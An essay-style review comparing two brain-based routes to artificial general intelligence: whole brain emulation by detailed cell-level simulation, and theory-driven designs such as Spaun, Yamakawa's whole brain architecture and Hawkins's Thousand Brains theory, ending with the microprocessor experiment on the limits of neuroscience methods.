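# Whole-brain theory and detailed biological simulation as routes to artificial general intelligence

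## Two ways to get general intelligence from the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Human brains already do this work, so researchers have looked to them for a design in two ways. On the *theory route*, they try to find out what each part of the brain computes and how the parts work together, then build a machine on the same principles. On the *simulation route*, they measure how a brain's cells are arranged, work out how each kind of cell behaves, and simulate the whole brain on a computer. If the measurements and cell models are good enough, the simulation should be intelligent even if no one can explain why.

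The best-known form of the simulation route is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a particular brain and model each of its cells. Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 Oxford workshop.

### Cells, wiring and chemistry

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike, when those signals push its voltage past a threshold. The spike travels along a thin fibre, the axon, to synapses, the points of contact with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to spike. Many synapses grow stronger or weaker with use, and much of learning depends on these changes. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, *NeuroAI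 for AI Safety*, 2024).

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which cell connects to which, but it generally does not show how strong the connections are. Mineault and colleagues note that in some cases strength appears to matter more to the brain's dynamics than the connection itself. Researchers can estimate strength only loosely from the size of a synapse.

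Functional recording fills part of that gap, because it measures what neurons do in a living animal. Calcium imaging, which films neurons carrying a fluorescent indicator, now covers about a million cells in the mouse cortex but is too slow to catch single spikes in many kinds of neuron. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond, but typically in only a few hundred to a few thousand cells. In *State of Brain Emulation*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found no case, in any species, of researchers recording more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution.

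Even a perfect recording would leave causes unclear. If two neurons tend to fire together, one may drive the other, or a third cell may drive both. To find out, researchers collect perturbation data by switching chosen neurons on or off and recording how the rest of the network responds. They often switch the neurons with optogenetics, a technique that makes them sensitive to light.

Neuromodulators are chemical signals, such as dopamine, that change the responses of many neurons. They often spread through the fluid between cells instead of crossing a synapse, so a wiring diagram does not show where they go. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators, with more being discovered every year. Most brain models still leave them out, although Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would probably have to include all their interactions because neuromodulation affects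 mood, learning and perception.

Anyone simulating all this has to choose a *level of detail*, the finest biological feature that the simulation represents. A *point neuron* leaves out the cell's shape and only adds up its inputs, firing when they reach a threshold. A *compartment model* divides the neuron into segments and computes the voltage and ion currents in each, which takes much more computation. For networks of 30,000 to 50,000 of these detailed neurons, Mineault and colleagues give a figure of about 500 processor-core hours for one second of biological time.

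### Knowing how without knowing why

The case for the simulation route rests on Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of knowledge. *Functional understanding* is knowing why a piece of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised as it is. *Detail knowledge* is knowing what that organisation is and how it responds to signals. Neuroscientists could in principle learn every component of the brain and every interaction between components and still not know how these produce intelligence. If the roadmap's central hypothesis is right, this would not prevent them from emulating a brain, because an emulation needs only a database of low-level facts about the brain and a set of local update rules, which give each component's next state from its present state and its inputs.

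For example, some neuroscientists think that rhythmic, synchronised firing binds separate features into one concept. A detailed simulation would produce these rhythms even if the modeller had never heard of this idea, provided the simulated cells and connections were correct and complete. An engineer working from a theory of the brain has to know that the rhythms matter, and what they are for, or he will leave them out.

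The two routes also differ in the level at which they study the brain. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three: the problem the brain solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. Mineault and colleagues put detailed brain simulation at the level of implementation. The theory route needs to explain the problem and the algorithm, but it can leave out any biology that plays no part in the computation. Mineault and colleagues compare this to aeroplanes, which did not need feathers.

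The hypothesis is weaker than it first looks. As Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge a page later, "Brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Researchers have to decide what to measure, and a team that leaves receptor proteins out of its scan has already assumed something about what receptors contribute. Researchers also have to judge whether the running model is behaving properly, which takes some knowledge of what brains do at larger scales. The simulation route therefore still needs a good theory of the brain's parts, although it doesn't need a theory of the whole.

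Whole brain emulation also requires *scale separation*, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap's term for a level of detail at which the brain's behavior can be predicted without simulating the levels below. Computers have such a level, since one can predict what a program will do from its logic operations and ignore the currents in the transistors. In a turbulent fluid, however, the large eddies cannot be predicted without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to have no such level.

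Nobody knows where the cut-off lies, if there is one. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from abstract computational modules at the top to quantum interactions at the bottom. Lower levels require less understanding but more computing power. In an informal poll, most participants in the Oxford workshop chose a level between networks of simple spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites inside each cell. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes. The participants were a small group already interested in the project, and they voted before anyone had emulated a brain, so the poll is better evidence that the question was unsettled than that any of these levels is the right one.

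The roadmap covers the theory route in less detail, mainly as a competitor. Sandberg and Bostrom write that anyone who reached a high-level understanding of the brain could probably use it to build artificial intelligence directly. A separate dispute is whether a theory of the whole brain is harder to get than complete knowledge of its parts.

### Same outputs or same workings

The simulation route takes its name from the everyday use of "simulation" for any computer model of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word more narrowly, for a model that reproduces what a system does. They call a model an *emulation* if it also reproduces the system's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

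They give the difference a formal version. Let a system have an internal state *x*, which changes according to a rule *f* and the inputs *I*, and let a second rule *g* turn that state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has its own state *X* and rules *F* and *G*. It simulates the system if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A program that lets a modern computer run software for an old one is an emulator in this sense. It copies the old machine's processor and memory but ignores its electronics, because their details don't affect how the software runs.

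No model of a brain could strictly meet the definition, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial error grows until the model diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Under this standard, the model doesn't have to do what the original did at a given moment, only something the original might have done.

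Zanichelli and colleagues adopt these definitions and illustrate them with a large language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. More training on the same diary would not fix this, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain, and many different mechanisms could have produced the same text.

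The example concerns a particular person, but AGI does not require reproducing one. A machine could do the full range of human intellectual work with nothing inside it resembling a brain. Matching the brain's internal workings still matters for simulation, because the builders have no theory that predicts how the model will behave in untested situations. Their only reason to expect intelligent behaviour there is that the same causes produce the model's behaviour as in a brain that would have behaved intelligently. If the causes differ, they lose that reason and are in the same position as the diary's reader.

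How closely a model must match the brain is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it has at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the animal's brain. They also propose a threshold called a "minimal brain emulation" and grade models against it on seven scales, including wiring, plasticity, neuromodulation and time resolution. A model that meets the threshold is only a candidate, and researchers must separately measure how faithfully it predicts the real brain.

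### "Whole-brain models" of another kind

In much of neuroscience, "whole-brain model" means a coarse model of activity passing between brain regions, so many papers with the phrase in their titles have little to do with getting general intelligence from the brain. The standard software is The Virtual Brain, which Sanz Leon, Knock and colleagues presented in a 2013 paper of the same name as a platform for simulating the large-scale signals that brain scanners pick up.

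*Virtual Brain Inference (VBI)* (Ziaeemehr, Woodman and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers build such a model for an individual. A magnetic resonance (MRI) scan divides the person's brain into regions. A second type of MRI scan traces the bundles of fibres running through the brain, and software counts the fibres that join each pair of regions. The modellers represent each region with a *neural mass model*, a small set of equations for the average activity of a large population of neurons. They then adjust the parameters until the output resembles recordings of the person's brain, for instance from electrodes on the scalp (EEG) or from a scanner that tracks blood oxygen (functional MRI). One of the paper's test cases, which used artificial data so that the right answers were known, had 88 regions and 89 unknown parameters, whereas the human brain has 100 trillion synapses.

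In this literature, "connectome" can also mean the table of links between regions, which is easy to confuse with the synapse-level map. *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex*, for example, uses a "connectome" of 998 nodes in 66 regions, so each node represents a huge number of cells.

These models are useful for studying epilepsy, stroke or anaesthesia. But *Functional Whole-Brain Models* (Senden, Dalla Porta and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of them generate realistic brain activity without performing any cognitive or behavioural function. One exception is a model of 30 areas of the macaque cortex, which could hold an item in working memory through self-sustaining activity across several areas, without being trained on the task. Still, a region-level model is not by itself a theory of intelligence or a simulation of cells, so progress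 in the field does not automatically mean progress on either route.

### Between the two poles

Some projects simulate individual neurons on a human scale but copy no particular brain. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. They derived the network's architecture from MRI scans, which cannot resolve synapses. To save memory, their software can also regenerate synapses by a fixed procedure when it needs them instead of storing them. The network therefore has as many synapses as a human brain, but nobody measured those synapses in a real one. The team emphasizes its results on speed and efficiency, and by those measures computing has advanced much further than the collection of brain data.

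Generic simulations of this kind are closer to detailed biological simulation than to whole-brain theory, since their builders do not claim to know how the whole brain produces intelligence. But the builders still need a modest theory of the brain, because they have to invent rules for whatever the scans leave out, such as how to wire up a hundred trillion synapses.

Brain-inspired AI lies closer to the theory pole. Its builders borrow selected features of the brain and engineer the rest. CORnet, a family of image-recognition networks that Senden and colleagues discuss, has four stages that mirror four areas of the primate visual system, with feedback loops inside each stage. Its units are otherwise ordinary deep-learning components, and its skill comes from training on a task. Such systems are hard to classify because training finds their settings, so their designers need neither a full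 theory of vision nor a scan of a visual cortex. Senden and colleagues caution that when the network succeeds, it is difficult to tell whether the borrowed biology explains its success.

Their proposed "functional whole-brain model" would narrow the gap between the two approaches. It would take its regional properties and the wiring between regions from real brains, use continuous-time equations, and produce signals that researchers could compare with brain scans. It would also learn to see, hear and plan movements within a single anatomical structure. It would not be an emulation, because it would not include individual cells, and they want to use it to test hypotheses about brains.

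### What each route has to supply

| | Theory route | Simulation route |
|---|---|---|
| **Theory** | What each part of the brain computes, and how the parts produce general intelligence together | How neurons, synapses and chemical signals behave, down to the chosen level of detail |
| **Data** | Enough anatomy, recordings and behaviour to choose between rival theories | A connectome, plus the strengths, cell properties, neuromodulation and learning rules that it does not show |
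| **Computing power** | Unknown until there is a theory; possibly far less than a simulation, if most of the biology proves dispensable | Enough to update every modelled component of the brain, and a simulated or robotic body and its surroundings |
| **Test of success** | The machine does the full range of intellectual work; a match with brain data supports the theory but is not necessary for AGI | The model predicts activity and responses to perturbation that its builders did not fit it to, and then behaves and learns as a human being does |

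The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain range from 10^18 operations a second for a model with simple spiking neurons to 10^25 for one that includes metabolites.

The tests are less settled than they look in the table. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success, and a model can reach the lower ones without being intelligent. A "functional brain emulation" only has to show basic activity of the right type, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. AGI would come at the next level, with a "species generic" emulation that has the full human range of behaviour and learning capacity. AGI does not require the further level of copying a recognisable individual.

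Behaviour is hard to score even for animals, because a good model of a chaotic system will still diverge from the original. Mineault and colleagues discuss an "embodied Turing test" as one way round this. A judge watches a virtual beaver in surroundings beyond those used for its training and decides whether it acts as real beavers do, without expecting it to repeat one real beaver's exact actions. Brain emulations do not yet have a standard set of tests. Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on brain mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that researchers disagree about what would be "good enough", with some thinking functional data will suffice and others insisting on biophysical accuracy.

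## Spaun, the whole brain architecture approach and the Thousand Brains theory

### Spaun

In 2012 Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada built Spaun, a model that could take in a picture of a digit, use it in a mental task, and draw the answer with a simulated arm. *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (Eliasmith, Stewart and colleagues, 2012) describes the model, which had 2.5 million spiking point neurons, or about one for every 34,000 in a human brain. Without being changed between tasks, Spaun could do eight of them: copying a digit, recognising one, gambling for rewards, recalling a list, counting, answering questions about a list, completing a pattern of symbols, and solving puzzles like those in a standard test of reasoning.

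The group started from functions and worked down to cells. In their design, a chain of visual areas compresses the image. Parts of the prefrontal and parietal cortex hold items in working memory, another prefrontal area computes how one item relates to the next, and motor areas turn the result into arm movements. The basal ganglia, a cluster of structures deep in the brain, select the next operation, and the thalamus opens the routes between cortical areas that this operation needs. Neuroscientists had a lot of evidence that the basal ganglia help to select actions, but having one patch of prefrontal cortex compute relations between symbols was closer to a design decision.

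To get from functions to neurons, the group used a method called the Neural Engineering Framework, which works rather like a compiler. Everything the model handles is a vector, a list of numbers *x*. Each neuron *i* in a population has a preferred direction *eᵢ* and receives a current

Jᵢ = αᵢ(eᵢ · x) + bᵢ

where αᵢ is a gain and bᵢ a constant background current. The neuron therefore fires fastest when *x* points in its preferred direction. If aᵢ(x) is its firing rate, a weighted sum over the population can recover *x*, or some function of *x* that the designer wants:

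f(x) ≈ Σ aᵢ(x) dᵢ

The software finds the weights *dᵢ* by least squares, choosing those that give the smallest average squared error over many sample values of *x*. The strength of the synapse from neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next population is then αⱼ(eⱼ · dᵢ). The designer only has to specify what each population should compute and where it should send the result. A population that feeds back to itself with weights for f(x) = x keeps firing in the same pattern after its input stops, which serves as working memory.

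List recall shows how the parts work together. The experimenters show Spaun a code for the task, then the digits 4, 2 and 9 one at a time, then a question mark. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and the visual areas reduce these 784 numbers to 50. The model then exchanges the 50 numbers for a longer vector that stands for the concept, such as FOUR. To keep the order, it combines each concept with a vector for its position by circular convolution (written ⊛), an operation that mixes two vectors into a third of the same length. Working memory holds the sum:

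M = P1 ⊛ FOUR + P2 ⊛ TWO + P3 ⊛ NINE

Meanwhile, the basal ganglia compare the model's state with a set of stored conditions. When the question mark appears, the condition for recall matches best, and the thalamus opens a route from working memory to a decoding network. That network convolves *M* with the inverse of P1, which gives FOUR plus some noise, and another network replaces the noisy vector with the nearest one in its vocabulary. The motor areas expand FOUR into pen strokes, the arm draws a 4, and the cycle repeats for the other two positions.

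The model uses much of the same machinery for the reasoning puzzles. Given 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5 and 55, it computes a vector for the change from each item to the next, averages these vectors, applies the average to 55 and draws 555. Some of its mistakes resembled people's. For instance, it recalled the beginnings and ends of lists better than the middles, although the group had not fitted it to that result. It recognised 94 per cent of unfamiliar handwritten digits, against about 98 per cent for people.

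Spaun could not learn a ninth task. The group had trained the visual areas on images of digits beforehand, the compiler had computed most of the other connections, and the designers had written the conditions for choosing operations. Only the gambling task changed synapses while the model ran, with a dopamine-like signal strengthening or weakening the connections behind each of three choices. Eliasmith and colleagues also acknowledged that the eye could not move, the model's concepts hardly went beyond digits, many brain areas were missing, and the included areas had too few neurons and only some of their real functions. Xuan Choo's doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0* (2018), enlarged the model to 6.6 million neurons and let it follow short instructions, but these relied on operations its designers had already built.

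So a functional account of several brain regions can be detailed enough to run, and the resulting model can perform more than one task. But the people who wrote Spaun's conditions supplied most of the flexibility that AGI would need. Yamakawa's own project is an explicit attempt at AGI. In *The whole brain architecture approach*, Yamakawa (2021) lists Eliasmith's project among related efforts but notes that it did not count as such an attempt.

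### The whole brain architecture approach

Hiroshi Yamakawa leads the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation that has promoted this approach since 2015. He argues that a general intelligence would probably combine many computational mechanisms, and that engineers cannot try all the combinations, so he proposes to consider only those laid out like a brain. Very few people know enough neuroscience and software engineering to build such a system alone, so he divides the work between people who know the brain, who write a specification called a *brain reference architecture*, and programmers, who build from it.

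The specification has two parts. The *brain information flow* is a graph of the brain's anatomy in which the nodes are circuits and the arrows are bundles of axons. The *hypothetical component diagram* is the kind of chart software engineers use to show what each part of a program computes and which signals pass between the parts. Each component in the diagram must correspond to a circuit in the anatomy, and each arrow to a bundle of axons.

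The smallest node is a *uniform circuit*, a group of neurons of one cell type in one region. Yamakawa chose it because a receiving neuron can chemically identify the type of cell contacting it, so the group's output can plausibly have a single meaning, like a variable in a program. A coarser unit, such as the whole hippocampus, would allow too many possible designs, and a finer one that included the chemistry inside cells would make the software harder to design and require more computation to run. The Oxford workshop on emulation was divided over the same question of level of detail, and Yamakawa's answer, like those given there, is still a hypothesis.

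A designer fills in the diagram by a procedure that Yamakawa calls structure-constrained interface decomposition. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) sets out the steps:

1. Collect the anatomy of a region and its surroundings.
2. Choose an overall function for the region that fits its inputs and outputs.
3. Break this function into smaller ones, giving one to each circuit and using only connections that the anatomy contains. Write down as many workable diagrams as possible.
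4. Reject the diagrams that contradict findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development.

The region should not be too small, because a simple circuit will fit almost any function and there will be nothing to reject.

Yamakawa's worked example is the basal ganglia, with reinforcement learning, or learning from reward, as the overall function. One well-known algorithm for this, actor-critic learning, needs a component that estimates the value of each action and a component that computes how far the latest outcome differed from what was expected:

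δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward, *V(s)* and *V(s′)* are the estimated values of the situation before and after the action, and γ discounts later rewards. In the diagram, part of the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia, becomes the component that calculates action values. The substantia nigra pars compacta, a small group of dopamine neurons, becomes the component that calculates δ, and the dopamine pathway leaving it becomes the arrow that carries δ to other components.

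This is an easy case, because computational neuroscientists had already matched the algorithm to the circuit. They usually identify a circuit's function by finding activity that tracks something in the outside world, such as a reward or the animal's position. In most of the brain, signals from many sources mix, and the activity can't be interpreted so clearly. Yamakawa developed the procedure for those regions, since anatomists often know the wiring even where nobody can interpret the activity.

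Wiring alone is not enough to determine a circuit's function, though. The guide gives the example of two groups of inhibitory neurons that suppress each other. The more strongly driven group silences the other, wherever the circuit is in the brain. Such a circuit could select an action or select between two interpretations of an image. To decide which, the designer has to check whether the meanings assigned to its incoming and outgoing signals make sense together with those of neighbouring circuits.

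Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, in *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, applied the procedure to a harder case in January 2025. Their subject was the six-layered circuit found throughout the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex. They collected its wiring from seven publications and took dynamic Bayesian inference as the algorithm, which is a way of keeping an estimate of a hidden state *s* up to date as observations *o* arrive:

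p(sₜ | o₁…oₜ) ∝ p(oₜ | sₜ) × Σ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) p(sₜ₋₁ | o₁…oₜ₋₁)

The new estimate for each possible state is proportional to how well that state explains the latest observation, multiplied by how likely the state was given the previous estimate, summed over all previous states. Yamauchi and colleagues assigned the first factor, the sensory evidence, to excitatory neurons in layer 4, the predictions to cells in layer 3, and the resulting prior to one type of cell in layer 5. Inhibitory neurons normalise the product, and a second type of layer 5 cell carries the new estimate. Each assignment implies a pattern of activity that experimenters could look for.

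The team, however, chose Bayesian inference first and then selected the verified connections it needed, rather than deriving the algorithm from the wiring. They also warn that published anatomy underreports the connections onto inhibitory neurons, so some of the constraints are missing. They assume that the circuit has already learned how states change and how they produce observations, so they do not address how cortex learns.

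Yamakawa describes two checks on work of this kind. Reviewers first compare the specification with neuroscience. Each entry in the anatomy graph needs support from at least one peer-reviewed article, and a component diagram has to achieve its stated function while agreeing with known wiring and physiology. Once programmers have written the software, evaluators compare it with the specification. They check whether its structure matches the anatomy, whether each component behaves as the diagram requires, whether its activity resembles neural recordings, and how well the whole program performs. They might also disable a component to see whether the program fails in the same way as a patient with damage to the corresponding brain region.

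I put most weight on the recordings and the simulated damage, because software that faithfully implements a wrong hypothesis can pass the other tests.

The guide also lets designers depart slightly from the known anatomy. If no suitable uniform circuit is on record, they may add a temporary one and label its source "makeshift". Designers are meant to keep every diagram that survives the fourth step, even if two contradict each other, because a hypothesis that looks worse for one region may fit its neighbours better. This is sensible when so little is known, but it puts off the choice between rival theories until someone joins the regions together.

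The approach's coverage of the brain depends on which half of the specification one counts. The Initiative has compiled an anatomy graph for the entire brain, according to the April 2024 revision of its guide. The graph is a composite of several species, with the neocortex taken from humans and other apes and most of the rest from rodents. *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants, reports that by fiscal year 2023 the group had used language models to help load data from about 250 papers. Anatomical data is also becoming easier to get. Senden and colleagues describe open tools that supply connection strengths, transmission delays, cell densities and receptor profiles from human brain atlases.

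The functional half is piecemeal. Yamakawa's group first used the procedure to find which part of the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, tracks an animal's position from the animal's own movements. *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* and later work extended this to the surrounding circuit, and *Hippocampal formation-inspired global self-localization* applied it to a robot that has to work out where it is after someone moves it. *Brain-consistent architecture for imagination* proposes five components, one of which represents the whole neocortex as a distributed memory. More recent datasets are narrow. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of TM25CILsSpiralingHypothesis* (Miyamoto, Tawatsuji and Yamakawa) describes a hypothesis about how habits form in the basal ganglia. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of SK25LHbDepressionModel* (Ko, Tawatsuji and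 Matsui, November 2025) maps a loop of four cell groups linked to depression but assigns them no functions. BRAES (2023), the portal where the Initiative reviews and publishes these datasets, gives no figure for the share of the brain they cover.

Yamakawa set four milestones in 2021: an anatomy graph of almost the whole brain, a component diagram of almost the whole brain, integrated software, and a search for AGI designs by running that software in a virtual environment. The group has a version of the anatomy graph, but the published diagrams are far from meeting the second milestone.

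Integrating components may be harder than filling in the remaining regions. Suppose one team builds software for navigation and another for planning, and both programs contain a component for the same hippocampal circuit. The two components will probably do different things, because each team designed its own for one task, whereas a brain uses one circuit for both. Yamakawa proposes keeping the more faithful component or writing a new one that does both jobs. Teams can use the shared anatomy to identify which components to merge, an advantage over ordinary software, but they still have to work out how to merge them. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* describes one possible common framework, in which every component is a probabilistic model of its inputs.

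### The Thousand Brains theory

A theorist could skip much of this labelling if the neocortex did the same thing everywhere, as the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle suggested in 1978. Cortex looks broadly similar across regions, and he proposed that every area performs the same basic operation and handles vision or touch because of what it is connected to. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the company Numenta to study the cortex, has built the best-known theory based on this idea.

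Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) set out the Thousand Brains theory in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells in the Neocortex*. The theory's basic unit is the cortical column, a small patch of cortex through all its layers. Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 of them. Hawkins and colleagues claim that each column learns models of complete objects. In the usual account of vision, early areas detect edges, later ones combine them into shapes, and only the last areas represent whole objects.

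A column that receives touch from a fingertip exploring a mug stores each feature it senses, such as a curved edge, together with the finger's location relative to the mug. When the finger moves, the column updates the location and predicts the next feature. To identify an unknown object, it starts with every object it has learned that contains the first feature and eliminates those whose predictions fail as the finger moves. Columns that receive input from other fingers, or from the eyes, do the same, and the columns exchange their remaining candidates so that they settle on an answer sooner. The theory takes its name from this voting among many models of the same object.

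The location signal is the most speculative part. Hawkins and colleagues base it on grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal walks around, and propose that every column contains something similar. *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation* (Long and Zhang, 2021) reported grid cells in the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. But those cells tracked the rat's position in a room, while the theory requires cells that track a fingertip's position on an object.

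If the theory is right, a builder needs only one learning algorithm, a format for messages between columns and a plan of their connections, and the system learns the rest from experience. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the related argument that a learning algorithm is much simpler than the trained brain it produces. *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026) goes further than Hawkins by proposing that the neocortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, run variants of one memory algorithm that fits into 50 lines of code. The algorithm's brevity is weak evidence that it is biologically plausible, since a great many short algorithms exist and the brain doesn't run most of them, but Overmann treats it as strong evidence.

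The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has implemented the theory in open-source software called Monty, after Mountcastle. Its learning modules represent cortical columns. Each one receives features and their positions from a sensor, builds three-dimensional models of objects, and can request a movement that would help distinguish between its two best guesses. The modules use ordinary coordinates instead of simulated grid cells, so Monty tests the theory's algorithm but not its biology.

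Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) evaluated Monty in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, using simulated versions of 77 household objects. Monty had to name each object and work out its orientation. It coped with noise and unfamiliar orientations, learned new objects without losing old ones, and needed fewer movements when modules voted. It also learned with far less computation than the deep-learning systems they compared it with. The theory predicts these advantages. But locations and features are obviously useful for recognising the shape of a mug, and the theory's larger claim is that the same mechanism underlies language, mathematics and planning. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that columns represent abstract ideas as locations in abstract spaces, but experiments with Monty have not tested this.

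The theory also depends on the cortex being uniform in the respects that matter, and the evidence for this is mixed. The best support comes from rewiring experiments. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do, although their layout was less orderly. Yamauchi and colleagues also describe the six layers as preserved across sensory, motor and higher areas, with slight variations such as the thickness of layer 4.

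The differences are larger at the level of cells. *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (Tasic, Yao and colleagues, 2018) compared gene activity in single cells from a visual area and a frontal motor area of the mouse. The two areas shared most types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron appeared in only one of them. The column itself is also in doubt. *The cortical column* (Horton and Adams, 2005) reviewed the best-studied columnar patterns and found that some species lack them, and that they vary between individuals of the same species without obvious effect on the animals' abilities.

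A defender can reply that different cells may run the same algorithm with different settings. If so, the theory's main attraction is weaker, because someone would have to find the settings for each area. The ferret experiments show that auditory cortex can learn from visual input, which is compatible with both one universal algorithm and several algorithms that overlap in what they can learn.

Even if the neocortex were perfectly uniform, most of the brain would remain unexplained. The neocortex holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons, and the structures beneath it, which control hunger, fear, sleep and reward, do not consist of one repeated circuit.

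### What a comprehensive theory must contain

A theory good enough to build AGI from would have to explain at least how the brain learns, remembers and develops, how its regions work together, and what innate drives it has.

| | Spaun | Whole brain architecture | Thousand Brains theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rules** | Reward learning in one task; the rest set in advance | Left to machine learning inside each component | Fast storage of features at locations |
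| **Innate drives** | A reward signal from the experimenter | Early data on fear and motivation | Outside the theory; engineers supply goals |
| **Memory** | Short lists | Hippocampal models, mainly of place | Models of objects |
| **Coordination between regions** | Selection among prewritten operations | Whole-brain wiring, with functions for some circuits | Voting and a common message format |
| **Development** | Absent | Absent | Absent; columns begin with their machinery in place |

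The three approaches have the most to offer on coordination. Spaun has a working mechanism for it, and the whole brain architecture approach has a map of the connections that such a mechanism would use. Their coverage of memory is less complete. A person can remember a single conversation for years, use it to answer a question nobody had thought of at the time, and go on learning without erasing it. Spaun's memory lasts for only one list. Monty keeps what it learns, but it learns only the shapes of objects.

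Spaun, the whole brain architecture approach and the Thousand Brains theory each have a rule for learning one kind of knowledge, respectively the value of a choice, the contents of a component and the features of an object. None of them has the rules AGI would need to learn a new skill that draws on several regions at once while each region is itself changing.

Innate drives are almost entirely missing from these approaches. Hawkins sees this as a benefit because he thinks an intelligent machine can work towards goals that people give it, without the emotions and urges of the older parts of the brain. He may be right about a machine that answers questions, but a child's drives also determine what the child attends to, practises and finds interesting, so they shape what the cortex learns. A theory would have to explain how genetically fixed circuits can attach value to things that the brain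 only learns to represent years later, such as money or a friend's good opinion. The grant report on Yamakawa's project mentions work on the amygdala, a structure involved in fear and motivation. That work begins to address fear, but not how innate circuits attach value to things learned later.

Development is the easiest omission to justify, because an engineer who understood the adult brain could in principle build it directly, without repeating its growth. This justification fails if the adult's abilities depend on the order in which they were learned, or on periods when some circuits are plastic and others are already fixed. Nobody knows how much adult abilities depend on these things, and none of the three attempts could find out, because each begins with a finished architecture.

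## The microprocessor experiment and the digital twin of mouse visual cortex

Spaun, the whole brain architecture approach and the Thousand Brains theory all began with guesses about what brain circuits compute. Many neuroscientists expect better data to replace much of this guessing. They hope that statistical analysis of a brain's full wiring and a full record of its activity will show how it works. Nobody has such data for a human or mouse brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the idea on a computer chip, because they had complete data for it and already knew how it worked.

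### Neuroscience methods on a chip

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing from the chip, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. Engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, so the wiring was enough to build a simulation that ran the original games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours" and recorded every transistor while each game started up.

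Computer science students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. To add two numbers, it takes them from small stores called registers and sends them through an adder, which is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether neuroscience methods would recover any of this.

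An algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections found several types of transistor in the wiring around three of the chip's registers. One type holds its state between ticks of the chip's clock, and another controls the registers' exchange of data with the rest of the chip. The pattern was real, but the transistors are all physically the same, and the grouping did not come close to describing how the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

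They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. This imitates a lesion study, in which researchers infer what a brain part does from what an animal can't do without it. Disabling a transistor made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Those 186 belong to simple circuits such as adders, which aren't specific to any game, but by the usual logic of lesion studies some of them would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

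Correlating activity with events on the screen was just as misleading. Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning, meaning how its firing rate varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and found a few transistors whose spike rate varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five they show is directly involved in setting brightness. These transistors were probably more active in some stages of the game than in others, and those stages also differed in brightness.

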